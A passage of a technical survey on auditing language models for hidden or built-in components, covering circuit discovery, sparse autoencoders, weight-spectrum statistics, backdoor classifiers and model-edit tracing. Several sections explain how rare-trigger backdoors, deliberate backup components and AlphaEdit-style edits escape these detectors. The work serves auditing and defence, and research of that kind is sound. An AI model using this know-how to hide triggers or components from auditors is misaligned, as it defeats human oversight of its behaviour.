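Exact patching did worse than random scores, although it measures every individual effect correctly. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Exact patching is slow, so they used fewer examples. It also tests each connection with all the others intact, which may not predict the effect of removing several at once. The results also varied between models. On GPT-2, exact patching's circuits matched the model's behaviour slightly better than any other method's, but on Qwen2.5-0.5B it did much worse than attribution patching.

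Exact patching is therefore good for checking whether a component has an effect for a given pair of inputs, but not necessarily for assembling a circuit. ACDC also patches exactly, but it keeps earlier patches in place while testing each new connection, so its results can differ greatly from a ranking of individual effects.

Later in 2025, researchers entered new methods in a shared task based on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. In an audit of a mixed model, this filter could remove a built gate that opens on only a few of the test prompts, because its effect will look unstable.

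### Backup components and "or"

Trained networks often contain backup components that take over when an analyst disables the main one, so patching the main component has little effect even though the network normally relies on it. In GPT-2, Gupta and colleagues replaced the outputs of components that earlier researchers had assigned to the John-and-Mary circuit. On average, this changed the answer only 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent for components outside the circuit. (Both figures exclude the first MLP layer, which affected nearly every answer.) In a model they retrained to implement a simplified version of the circuit, replacing the median component's output changed the answer 99 per cent of the time.

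Compiled models usually have no backup components, which makes exact patching easier to interpret. A designer could deliberately add backups, though, which would remove this advantage.

A program can also create redundancy through its logic. Conmy and colleagues set the weights of a tiny transformer by hand so that two heads supplied the inputs x and y to an "or" operation:

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

When both heads output 1, the result is 1. It stays 1 if an analyst sets one head's output to zero, and falls to 0 only when both are zero. ACDC patches one head first and discards it because the output doesn't change. It then patches the other and keeps it because the output does change. The circuit it reports therefore contains only one of the two heads, and the order of testing determines which one. HISP found neither head, because the ReLU's input is −1 when both heads are on, where its slope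 is zero. Subnetwork probing found one head and several unnecessary connections.

A learned "or" would cause the same failures as this built one. Patching components in pairs would reveal both heads. Adding inputs on which only one head is active would also reveal them, because each head would then determine the answer at least once.

### More than one correct circuit

The "or" example also has two equally good circuits, because either head alone can reproduce the output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) found that such ambiguity is widespread. Different parts of a network can reproduce the same behaviour, and different algorithms can fit the same part. Sun and Toneva call the relationship between algorithms and circuits many-to-many.

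Bhaskar and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. They ran Edge Pruning 12 times on each of three tasks, changing only the random starting point. The circuits were about the same size and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. But a typical pair of circuits shared only 50 to 70 per cent of the connections found in either one.

A compiled model comes with a reference circuit, but other circuits might also work. If a method returns a different circuit, the tester should check whether it reproduces the model's outputs, including when activations outside it change, before counting it as a failure. The perfect recoveries on Tracr models suggest that small compiled programs without redundancy have few alternative circuits. The same would probably be true of a learned network with equally little redundancy.

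### Components that the test inputs never activate

None of these methods can detect a component whose output is the same on both inputs and in every patched run. On two ordinary prompts, the multiplying Qwen's added modules output zero both times, so their attribution score is zero, with or without integrated gradients. ACDC removes the modules' connections because patching them changes nothing. Edge Pruning removes them too, because it penalizes keeping connections and these contribute nothing. Zero patches do not help, because the modules' output is already zero.

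A learned component with a rare trigger goes undetected for the same reason. If a network learned to behave differently after a secret phrase, and the component responsible had no effect without the phrase, circuit discovery on prompts that lack the phrase would miss that component.

Even when the analyst knows the trigger, the choice of inputs determines which parts of the component patching reveals. If only one prompt in the pair contains a multiplication problem, patching can reveal the gate that switches the module on. If both prompts contain multiplication problems with different digits, patching can reveal the parts that process the digits, but it may miss the gate because the gate is open in both runs. The analyst should therefore test both kinds of pair.

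If the trigger is unknown, the auditor can still record which components never changed their output across the test set. A score of zero for these components means only that the experiment did not test them.

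## Testing sparse autoencoders on compiled components

An analyst trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from a broad sample of text and then examines the directions it has found. This doesn't require naming a quantity, as a probe does, or choosing a task, as circuit discovery does, so an SAE might reveal a component that nobody suspected. A brief search found no published study that trains an SAE on a Tracr-style compiled transformer. The available evidence is indirect and comes from the SAE's training objective, tests on artificial activations with known features, and experiments on networks with random weights.

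### The objective

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list f of numbers that are zero or positive, one for each direction in a dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its number and adds up the results:

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The entries of f are called latents, and the columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

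‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is λ times the total activation of the latents, and it pushes most latents to zero. The directions must have length 1, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions. The constant b_dec is not penalized. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each token.

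The objective makes sense only if each activation is a sum of feature directions with most of the coefficients equal to zero, which is how *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) models activations. Analysts also expect more features than dimensions, so they make the dictionary many times larger than the activation vector. Dhor and Chen (2026) point out in *Intrinsic Structure* that the objective concerns only the activations of one layer and ignores the computations that produced them or will use them.

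### Applying the objective to a compiled model

The running-fraction model only partly fits this description. Its features are linear, but they are not in superposition, and four or five of the 14 directions are active at a typical token.

The running fraction of x's becomes less sparse as inputs get longer. If a quarter of the letters are x, the fraction is above zero at 97 per cent of the positions in a 100-token input. Loom stores its bits as −1 or +1, so they are never zero.

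Default sparsity settings from language models would not usefully constrain such a small SAE. TopK SAEs often keep 32 latents per token. In 14 dimensions, any 14 perpendicular directions and their opposites can reconstruct every activation exactly with at most 14 latents active. A TopK SAE with k = 32 could therefore reach zero error without finding any of the compiler's directions.

The version with a penalty does distinguish between dictionaries, but the one with the lowest loss is not the compiler's. Four differences follow from the arithmetic:

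- **The constant disappears.** The direction that always holds 1 can go into b_dec, which is free, so no latent would represent it.
- **Two variables merge.** After the first MLP layer, tokens:x and is_x are always equal. With separate latents, an x costs λ for each, or 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions needs an activation of √2, which costs only 1.41λ. The merged direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each variable.
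- **Letters and positions combine.** The same saving applies to a letter and a position that occur together, so a latent for "a in second place" is cheaper than one latent for a and another for second place. There are only 16 such pairs. With the common choice of 32 latents per dimension, the dictionary would have 448 latents, which leaves ample room for all of them.
- **The running fraction splits.** In the 100-token case, the fraction is usually near 1/4. Storing 1/4 in b_dec and using one latent for values above it and another for values below cuts the penalty on this direction by about three quarters.

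An analyst who examined this dictionary would find latents for "x", "a in second place" and "more x's than usual". All three describe the activations correctly, but the program contains no variable for the second or third. The merged latent also hides the most important fact about the circuit, that the attention head copies `is_x` and not `tokens:x`. In related work, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* that latents that correlated with an input feature did not always causally affect the model's computation.

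If two variables in a learned network always agree, an SAE could merge them for the same reason. The only difference is that compiled models contain unusually many such cases.

### How large and how frequent a component must be

Suppose a component writes a feature with strength a in a direction that no other feature shares. If the matching latent has activation f, the loss from this feature is

(a − f)² + λf

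Setting the derivative to zero gives f = a − λ/2. Activations cannot be negative, so the latent stays at zero unless a is greater than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.8, a feature of strength 0.25 gets 0.05, and anything at or below 0.2 vanishes. (Some researchers put a factor of ½ before the squared error, which raises the cutoff from λ/2 to λ.)

How often the feature is active does not affect this condition. If it is active on a fraction p of tokens, p multiplies both the error and the penalty, so it cancels when the two are compared. When the condition holds, using a spare latent for even a very rare feature lowers the loss.

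Frequency matters when latents are scarce. Giving a feature its own latent lowers the average loss by

p · (a − λ/2)²

so common and strong features win the competition. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 10 that fires once per million tokens saves as much as a feature of strength 1 that fires 150 times per million.

A component that fires rarely also gives the SAE few examples from which to learn its direction. If it fires once per million tokens, 100 million tokens contain about 100 examples.

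Both limits also apply to learned features. However, a designer can choose how strongly a component writes to the residual stream, and a weak signal is enough if later built parts amplify it. The residual stream in the middle of a small language model might have a typical length of 28, the value that *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) copied from Pythia-160m for its artificial data. A variable of strength 1 would account for about 0.13 per cent of the squared length, so an SAE could leave it out and still have an excellent reconstruction score.

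### Tests with known features

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder directly on artificial activations generated from features they chose. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Conjecture reported that a simple autoencoder with a sparsity penalty recovered the true features of a toy dataset. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five active at a time. They recovered the features almost perfectly, but only within a certain range of sparsity penalties.

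SAEs did worse in later tests on harder data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features occur only when a broader one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and others tend to occur together. The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and measured how well each latent detected its closest feature, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained with the correct labels on the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974.

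The features in this benchmark are linear and sparse by design, so the SAEs' failures cannot be due to a wrong assumption about how features are represented. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the limitation is in the SAEs and how they are trained. They also found that the type of SAE with the best reconstruction, which selects its latents one after another, was poor at recovering the features. It reduced its reconstruction error by using the overlap between feature directions.

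Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested the effect of feature frequency in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while three other modern types recovered almost none. When frequencies ranged from about 3 per million to 6 per hundred, the TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, yet all four types still explained about 71 per cent of the variance. A built component with a rare trigger would be among the features that these SAEs missed.

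Plascencia (2026) reports the most thorough negative result in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. Plascencia trained the basic penalty-based SAE on 256 features in 64 dimensions, varying the penalty, the dictionary size and the share of features that occur only with a parent feature. Recovery required every feature to have its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and none of 200 training runs achieved it. The median feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings, compared with about 0.34 for 256 random directions.

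Reconstruction was nearly perfect in these runs, but the SAEs used 10 to 28 times as large a share of their latents as the true features required. Training one setting for twice as long raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Doubling the number of latents in another setting helped more, raising it from 0.572 to 0.712. Plascencia then ran 3,300 further fits with the usual training method, which uses small batches of data, and again found no full recovery. (A third of these fits could not have succeeded, because they had only 128 latents.)

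The size and frequency limits do not explain these failures. Even with the largest penalty, the cutoff was only 0.01, while every active feature had a strength of at least 1. The rarest features still appeared about 256 times in the training data. An SAE can therefore miss a feature that is strong and common enough to warrant a latent, because training settles on a different dictionary. For the same reason, an SAE trained on the running-fraction model might not reach the low-loss dictionary described above.

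| Data | Features | Dimensions | Active at once | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues, toy data | 512 | 256 | 5 | nearly perfect recovery |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 4 to 8 | no full recovery |
| Korznikov and colleagues, varying frequency | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 43% recovered |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | F1 of 0.88 |
| Running-fraction model | 14 | 14 | 4 or 5 | untested |

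All the tested datasets have at least twice as many features as dimensions. A compiled model without superposition should be easier in this respect, but its variables depend on one another more strongly than most of the artificial features do.

Real language models have no list of true features. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) approximate one for a given task. For the sentence about John and Mary, they use attribution patching to find where the model processes each name and the order of the names, then use labelled prompts to calculate a direction for each possible value of these properties. In GPT-2, editing these supervised directions changed the model's answer as intended more than 90 per cent of the time. Editing SAE latents worked much less well, and for two of the three properties, changing even 16 latents had little effect.

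This method could miss a built component for the same reasons attribution patching could. In a compiled model, though, the tester can skip the approximation because the compiler supplies the directions.

### SAEs trained on random networks

An SAE can also produce convincing latents where there is no learned or designed computation. Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings (the input vectors that represent tokens) and randomised the rest. The third version was the model before training. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the input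 carried no consistent information.

They then scored the latents by automated interpretation. A language model reads examples of text on which a latent is active and writes a description, such as "words about economic development". It then sees new examples with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the marks are in the right places. The score is the area under the ROC curve for these judgements, over 100 latents per SAE.

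On the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction quality was often similar too. This is probably because text is already sparse, since any given word is rare and each has its own embedding. A random layer passes on much of this structure. Heap and colleagues showed in toy data that multiplying by a random matrix preserves it, and they found some evidence that random MLP layers make activations even sparser.

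In the random networks, a typical latent was active on a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers", while latents in later layers of the trained networks were active on a wider variety of tokens. Some of these latents still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues measured this variety as the entropy of a latent's activity across tokens, which distinguished trained from random models when the interpretability score did not. They claim that a high average score is insufficient evidence of learned computation, not that SAEs find nothing in trained networks.

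Two earlier studies cited by Heap and colleagues did find differences between trained and random networks. In a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues' own scores for random networks were also relatively low in the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. In the other study, Karvonen and colleagues used SAEs on chess models and found much more structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues attribute that difference to the data, since useful concepts in chess, such as a knight fork, are not necessarily sparse in the input. If they are right, random networks are a more serious problem for SAEs on text than on other data.

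Korznikov and colleagues later obtained a similar result by randomising the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs on a layer of Gemma-2-2B while fixing either the encoder or the decoder directions at random values, or letting the directions move only slightly from their starting values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted editing, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

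Interpretable latents are therefore weak evidence that a network computes anything, and even weaker evidence of whether a computation was learned or built. In the running-fraction model, latents for the unused letters b and c would get accurate descriptions, because the letters are in the input. The entropy measure helps only partly. A latent for the running fraction would be active on every letter, as in a trained network. But a latent for is_x would be active on a single letter, like one in a random network, even though the MLP layer computes is_x and the output depends on it.

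### Decomposing the weights instead

Because an SAE analyses activations, it can find a component only on inputs that activate it. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method called APD (attribution-based parameter decomposition). It represents the network's weights as a sum of components and trains these components to meet three conditions:

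1. Together they add up to the original weights.
2. On any one input, a few of them are enough to reproduce the network's output.
3. Each active component is simple, which means that its matrices have low rank. A matrix of rank one reads from a single direction and writes to a single direction.

The three features that share a plane can illustrate the method. Their weight matrix has two rows and three columns, one column for each feature. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) treats the separate columns as the true mechanisms of such a network, since a column has a role only when its feature is active. APD recovered such mechanisms with only a small error in this kind of network and in two other trained toy models.

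Braun and colleagues argue that a network's parameters are the natural place to look for its mechanisms, because gradient descent "iteratively etches a neural network's mechanisms into its parameter vector". *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) repeats the argument. The argument does not really depend on gradient descent, because a compiler also puts mechanisms into the weights. Braun and colleagues applied APD to a hand-coded network as well as to trained ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds that parameter decomposition assumes less than other methods about the form a computation takes, which should be an advantage for built components.

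Compiled attention could still cause trouble for APD, which uses gradients to estimate which components matter for an input. Braun and colleagues warn that a saturated softmax makes these estimates inaccurate. A newer version, stochastic parameter decomposition, avoids the problem by switching components off at random during training and learning which ones are needed to produce the output. Another extension searches for the combinations of switched-off components that damage the output most.

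These changes leave some difficulties with saturation. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) warns that if several mechanisms feed the same saturated softmax, the pressure to use few components may switch off all but the minimum, leaving an incomplete explanation. The same could happen within a single mechanism in the running-fraction model. Scaling the scoring matrix to one fifth would turn the attention head's scores of 100, 50 and 0 into 20, 10 and 0, and the output would change by less than 0.01 per cent. A decomposition could therefore treat one fifth of the matrix as active and assign the rest to a component that never seems to matter. APD's simplicity condition would favour this split because it penalises the size of the active part.

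Scale is the other obstacle. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that the largest demonstrations used models with about 100 million parameters. The Qwen model that multiplies has about 15 times as many.

### The missing experiment

The obvious test would train SAEs on a compiled transformer and its matched models. It could run as follows:

1. Choose a program with several intermediate variables, such as sorting, and prepare its compiled, learned and random versions.
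2. Train TopK SAEs and SAEs with a penalty at every layer. Vary the number of latents from one per compiled direction to 32 per dimension, keep k well below the number of dimensions, and repeat each setting with several random starting points. Include Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs as a baseline.
3. In the compiled model, compare each latent with the compiler's directions, and count merged variables separately from missing ones. In the other models, use labelled inputs to estimate the directions, as Venhoff and colleagues did.
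4. Change individual latents and check whether the output changes as the program predicts.
5. Attach the compiled component to a language model and vary how strongly it writes to the residual stream and how frequently its trigger occurs. Do the same with a learned component that computes the same function.

The last step would show most clearly whether it matters that a component was built or learned. If the SAE stops recovering both components at the same strength and frequency, only those two properties matter. If it stops recovering the built one sooner, the tester can look for the cause in how that component encodes its variables. Zeros in the weights cannot be the cause, since an SAE uses only activations. Rotating the compiled model's residual stream should also make little difference, because the SAE's objective depends only on lengths and angles.

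Analysts often score an SAE by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much the model's output degrades. That score would be misleading in this experiment, because compiled attention is so sensitive to small errors that an almost perfect dictionary could score poorly.

A compiled model would also let researchers test automated interpretation, which they cannot do with artificial activations. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard scores for SAEs against artificial features but had to leave out automated interpretation, because artificial features have no meaning that a language model could describe. Compiled variables do have a meaning, so if a language model describes a latent as "the share of x's so far", the tester can compare that description with the source code.

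## Testing weight statistics and anomaly detectors

Probes, circuit discovery and SAEs can all miss a component that no test input activates. A detector that examines only the weights can work without an input that activates the component, because the component's weights are in the model file. But the detector needs a standard for what normal weights look like, and nearly every published standard comes from trained networks.

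### Spectra

The open-source tool WeightWatcher uses the spectrum of a layer's weights to assess how well the layer is trained. For a weight matrix W with N rows, the spectrum is the set of eigenvalues λ of WᵀW / N, each of which measures how strongly W acts along one direction. The tool fits a power law to the largest eigenvalues, in which the number of eigenvalues near λ is proportional to λ^(−α). A small exponent α means that a few directions are far stronger than the rest. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), under the theory behind the tool, an α between 2 and 4 indicates a well-trained layer, an α above 4 indicates a layer that is close to random and needs more training, and an α below 2 indicates a layer that is probably overfitted.

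The evidence for this scale comes entirely from trained models. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) examined nearly 10,000 matrices from more than 50 pretrained architectures. The exponent lay between 2 and 4 for 70 to 80 per cent of them and below 2 for another 10 to 20 per cent, so it is not rare for a single matrix to fall outside the usual range. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) offers a partial explanation: noise in the optimiser, which is absent when a compiler sets the weights, can give individual weights a heavy-tailed distribution. The paper leaves open whether this noise also explains the spectra.

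A standard formula for the exponent, with n eigenvalues in the fit and λ_min the smallest of them, is

α = 1 + n / (sum of ln(λ / λ_min))

A compiled layer that copies each of 100 one-hot directions unchanged has equal eigenvalues, so every logarithm is zero and the exponent is infinite. On the scale above, this layer would count as untrained even though it copies perfectly.

In a mixed model, the error is more likely to go the other way. If a learned matrix has 500 eigenvalues in the fit and an exponent of 3, the sum of logarithms is 250. A built addition that reads one direction and writes one direction adds roughly one eigenvalue. Even if that eigenvalue is 100 times λ_min, it increases the sum by only 4.6 and lowers the exponent from 3.00 to 2.97.

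### Norms and trained classifiers

Most other detectors come from research on backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. An image classifier's last layer gives each class t the score w_t · h + b_t, where h is the network's internal description of the image. For a backdoor to work, the attacker's target class must get the highest score whenever the trigger is present, and training can achieve this by enlarging that class's weights w_t or its bias b_t. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) looked for this effect in seven backdoored models. In some, the target class's weights stood out from those of the other classes, and in at least one other, its bias did.

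This method uses the other classes of the same network, all of them learned, as its baseline, so it needs no outside collection of models. The multiplying Qwen keeps its original output layer, so comparing norms there would show no change. Checking every head and neuron would find components with very large weights, such as Tracr's attention heads, but built components don't have to have large weights.

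Another approach is to train a classifier on whole models labelled as clean or poisoned. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes such classifiers. One version puts all of a model's weights into a single list and looks for a linear rule that separates the two groups. This assumes that each position in the list means the same thing in every model, which is not guaranteed. Han and colleagues point out that reordering the neurons in a layer, and the next layer's weights to match, leaves the model's function unchanged. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders. Developers of these classifiers therefore align the models first, or subtract the weights of a shared reference model.

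Both groups in such a collection consist of trained models. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), whose own method has a language model review a summary of the weight change, also notes that the clean models used for earlier detectors do ordinary tasks. As far as its authors know, none of them contains a harmless rule that changes the output as narrowly as a backdoor does. A built-in calculator is such a rule, because it is inactive on nearly all text but completely determines the answer when it is active. A classifier trained only on ordinary clean models and backdoored ones might well label the calculator a backdoor.

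These classifiers also require examples of what they are meant to detect. The same paper describes TRACE, a detector that places a weight change on a scale between harmful and harmless reference changes. To detect backdoors with triggers, TRACE needed backdoored references, and even then its average area under the ROC curve was only 0.72. No comparable collection of built components exists for training a detector, although projects like Lehmann's could supply one.

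### Comparison with a trusted base model

Many models are altered copies of a public model. An auditor who has the original can subtract its weights to isolate the alteration. For the multiplying Qwen, the difference is zero for every original weight, so only the added heads and neurons remain. The auditor can find them this way without statistics, but can't tell from the subtraction what they do.

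Subtraction is less decisive if someone has also fine-tuned the model, because training changes nearly every weight a little. The auditor then has to decide which changes are unusual. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures how far a suspect model's changes deviate from those of clean fine-tuned models, and uses the largest deviation as the suspect model's score. The threshold is the highest score among clean models set aside for this purpose. The method flagged every backdoor in the study, across three families of small language models.

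The detector wrongly flagged two clean models that had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, scoring them at 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. Rescaling each model's changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. Backdoored models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold on SmolLM2, which was used to develop the method, but only 1.34 to 4.52 times on Qwen, where the threshold was based on a single clean model.

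If changing the learning rate can cause a false alarm, an auditor can't assume that the threshold will work for a built component, which no optimiser produced. The auditor also can't use base-model comparison on a model like Kim's, because the built tables were present from the start of training.

### How written weights differ from learned ones

The most detailed comparison of written and learned weights is Lehmann's study from November 2026. He prepared 20 families of puzzle games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, a public benchmark of interactive games, and kept them unpublished so that no language model could recall a solution. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and has to work out a sequence of moves or clicks. Nine language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which he calls writers, received each game's source code without the levels reserved for testing. The writers could revise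 their work up to three times after seeing how it failed.

In one condition, every writer set the 57,289 weights of the same network architecture. The resulting networks solved between 6 and 56 per cent of episodes on the reserved levels. Lehmann also trained this architecture on the levels shown to the writers, and the best trained network solved 11 per cent. A network trained on data that included the reserved levels solved 90 per cent, so the architecture did not prevent a higher score.

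Written networks also handled changes in the games' appearance much better than learned ones. When Lehmann redrew familiar levels in a new visual style, the success rate of the best learned networks fell from 92 to 13 per cent, while that of the networks written by GPT-6 Astra, the best writer, went from 79 to 78. The reason is visible in the first layer. In the written networks, 73 per cent of the channels that read colour either treated eight or more colours alike or repeated one detector for each of at least four colours. In the learned networks, every channel had a different pattern of weights for each of the 16 colours. Written and learned weights therefore differed within one architecture, but the networks also computed different things. A detector of written weights that relied on this difference would be detecting insensitivity to colour, which a network could also learn from suitable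 training data.

The zeros and round numbers depend less on the task. In the shared architecture, 97 per cent of the written weights were exactly zero, and 86 per cent of the rest were small integers or powers of two. The figures for the writers' own architectures were similar, at 93 and 90 per cent. Lehmann then checked models from *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, in which Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents write transformers for 17 tasks without training. Lehmann rebuilt 21 of the project's models for language tasks such as sentiment classification, and found that 99 per cent of their weights were zero and 95 per cent of the rest were small integers or powers of two.

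Both projects forbade fitting, and Lehmann acknowledges that this rule favours such networks. His sample also left out Mehta and colleagues' models for algorithmic tasks. On those tasks, the strongest agent mostly worked on removing parameters and reached a median of 166, which leaves fewer parameters that could be zero.

#### Sensitivity to noise

Written weights were also very fragile. Lehmann added random noise to every weight, scaled to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix, and measured success on the reserved levels. Each of the first three rows below is an average over 18 networks. The other rows compare the weights two writers produced under the normal instructions with those they produced when asked for robustness.

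| Networks | No noise | Noise of 1 in 10 million | Noise of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared architecture | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Shared architecture, noise on nonzero weights only | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Writers' own architectures | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| GPT-6 Astra, normal instructions | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra, asked for robust weights | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, normal instructions | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
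| GPT-6.1 Sol, asked for robust weights | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

At the lowest noise level, most of the damage came from adding noise to weights that had been zero. This noise turns tens of thousands of absent connections into weak ones, and the shared network passes its signals through the same block 128 times. If each pass doubled a stray signal, an error of one ten-millionth would exceed 1 after 24 passes.

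This suggests testing a model by adding a trace of noise and seeing whether it breaks. Rounding the weights would not work, because zeros, small integers and powers of two survive rounding unchanged. But rounding inside the calculation did change some of the decisions of 11 out of 60 written networks when they ran with a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic that graphics processors use by default.

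But the test would miss the robust networks. When asked for weights that could withstand noise of one part in a thousand, Astra and Sol wrote weights that were a few points less successful without noise but kept most of that success with it. That noise is about 10,000 times the level that halved the success of their normal weights. A third writer, Claude Opus 5.5, did not manage to write such robust weights. Written weights are therefore commonly but not necessarily fragile. The test is also weaker in a mixed model, where damage to a built component would show only on inputs that activate it, so the auditor would again have to look for the trigger.

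#### Architectures that cannot be trained

When Lehmann trained Astra's architectures from scratch, they solved 1 per cent of the test episodes, compared with 89 per cent when they used the weights Astra had written. In 9 of the 20 architectures, at least 99 per cent of the weights received no gradient because an early operation blocked it everywhere. Others diverged during training. Lehmann cautions that a different learner or a larger budget might succeed.

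An anomaly detector for such an architecture would have no successfully trained networks to use as its reference population.

#### Checking the writer's explanation

The writers had to explain which parts of their networks did what. For five successful networks in the shared architecture, Lehmann wrote down what should happen if he disabled the parts the writers had named, and then disabled them. Of his 17 predictions, 14 were correct. In a maze game, one group of channels was supposed to spread outwards from a starting cell to find a route, and setting these channels to zero reduced success from 0.97 to 0. In another network, disabling a memory cell for direction made no difference from the normal starting position but halved success from altered ones, so a test that used only normal starts would not have revealed the cell's purpose.

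The predictions came from the writers' explanations, not from any weight statistic. Between 86 and 99 per cent of the weights in these networks were zero, which narrowed down where to look. An auditor of an unknown component would have the sparse weights but not the explanation.

### Edits computed by a formula

A least-squares edit, which counts as a built component although data determine its entries, leaves none of these marks. The best-known method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced to change a single fact in a language model, such as the name of a country's chancellor. It adds the product of a column u and a row v to one MLP matrix:

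W′ = W + u vᵀ

If u is (1, 2, −1) and v is (3, 1), the three rows of the added matrix are (3, 1), (6, 2) and (−3, −1), all multiples of v. An auditor who has the original model can subtract its weights from the edited model's and will find this pattern in one matrix and zeros everywhere else. The pattern shows that the change has rank one, but it does not quite prove how the change was computed, because gradient descent can also train a rank-one LoRA adapter, which adds a matrix of the same form.

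Without the original weights, the auditor sees only the sum of those weights and the edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied what can still be recovered. One clue is that the edit can push many rows of the matrix in the same direction, which makes them more alike. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a similarity of 0.96. In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, more than 80 per cent of rows moved in the same direction, and the average similarity between rows rose as much as 175-fold. In Llama 3, about half the rows moved one way and half the other, so the effects cancelled and the average hardly changed. A detector tuned on the GPT models would have missed the same kind of edit in Llama 3.

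Youssef and colleagues also split each edited matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by strength. In GPT2-XL, the strongest piece pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, so removing it usually removed the edited fact. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several pieces. They removed up to 15 pieces and counted how often the model returned to its original answer. In a separate experiment, they trained a method called EditScope to identify the false answer an edit had inserted, using only the edited weights.

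| Model | Similarity of strongest piece to the edit | False answer named | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.98 | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 0.77 | 98% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 96% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | below 0.77 | 91% | 63% |

The last column uses the number of pieces that worked best for each model. An auditor could not choose that number without knowing the original answers. Removing the pieces from Llama 3 did not reduce its scores on six standard language tests, so a precautionary repair may do little harm.

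EditScope trains part of the model to produce the inserted answer when one of the model's matrices is replaced with an edited one. Youssef and colleagues trained it on 600 edits whose answers they knew, so unlike other weight-based methods, it has a reference population of built components. That helps only with components of the same kind. EditScope did about as well on MEND, another editing method, but on AlphaEdit it named the answer less than 3 per cent of the time. AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that matter little for the facts it is meant to preserve, and the edit no longer dominates the matrix. Youssef and colleagues could restore at most 64 per cent of the original answers in Llama 3, and doing so required removing 2,162 pieces.

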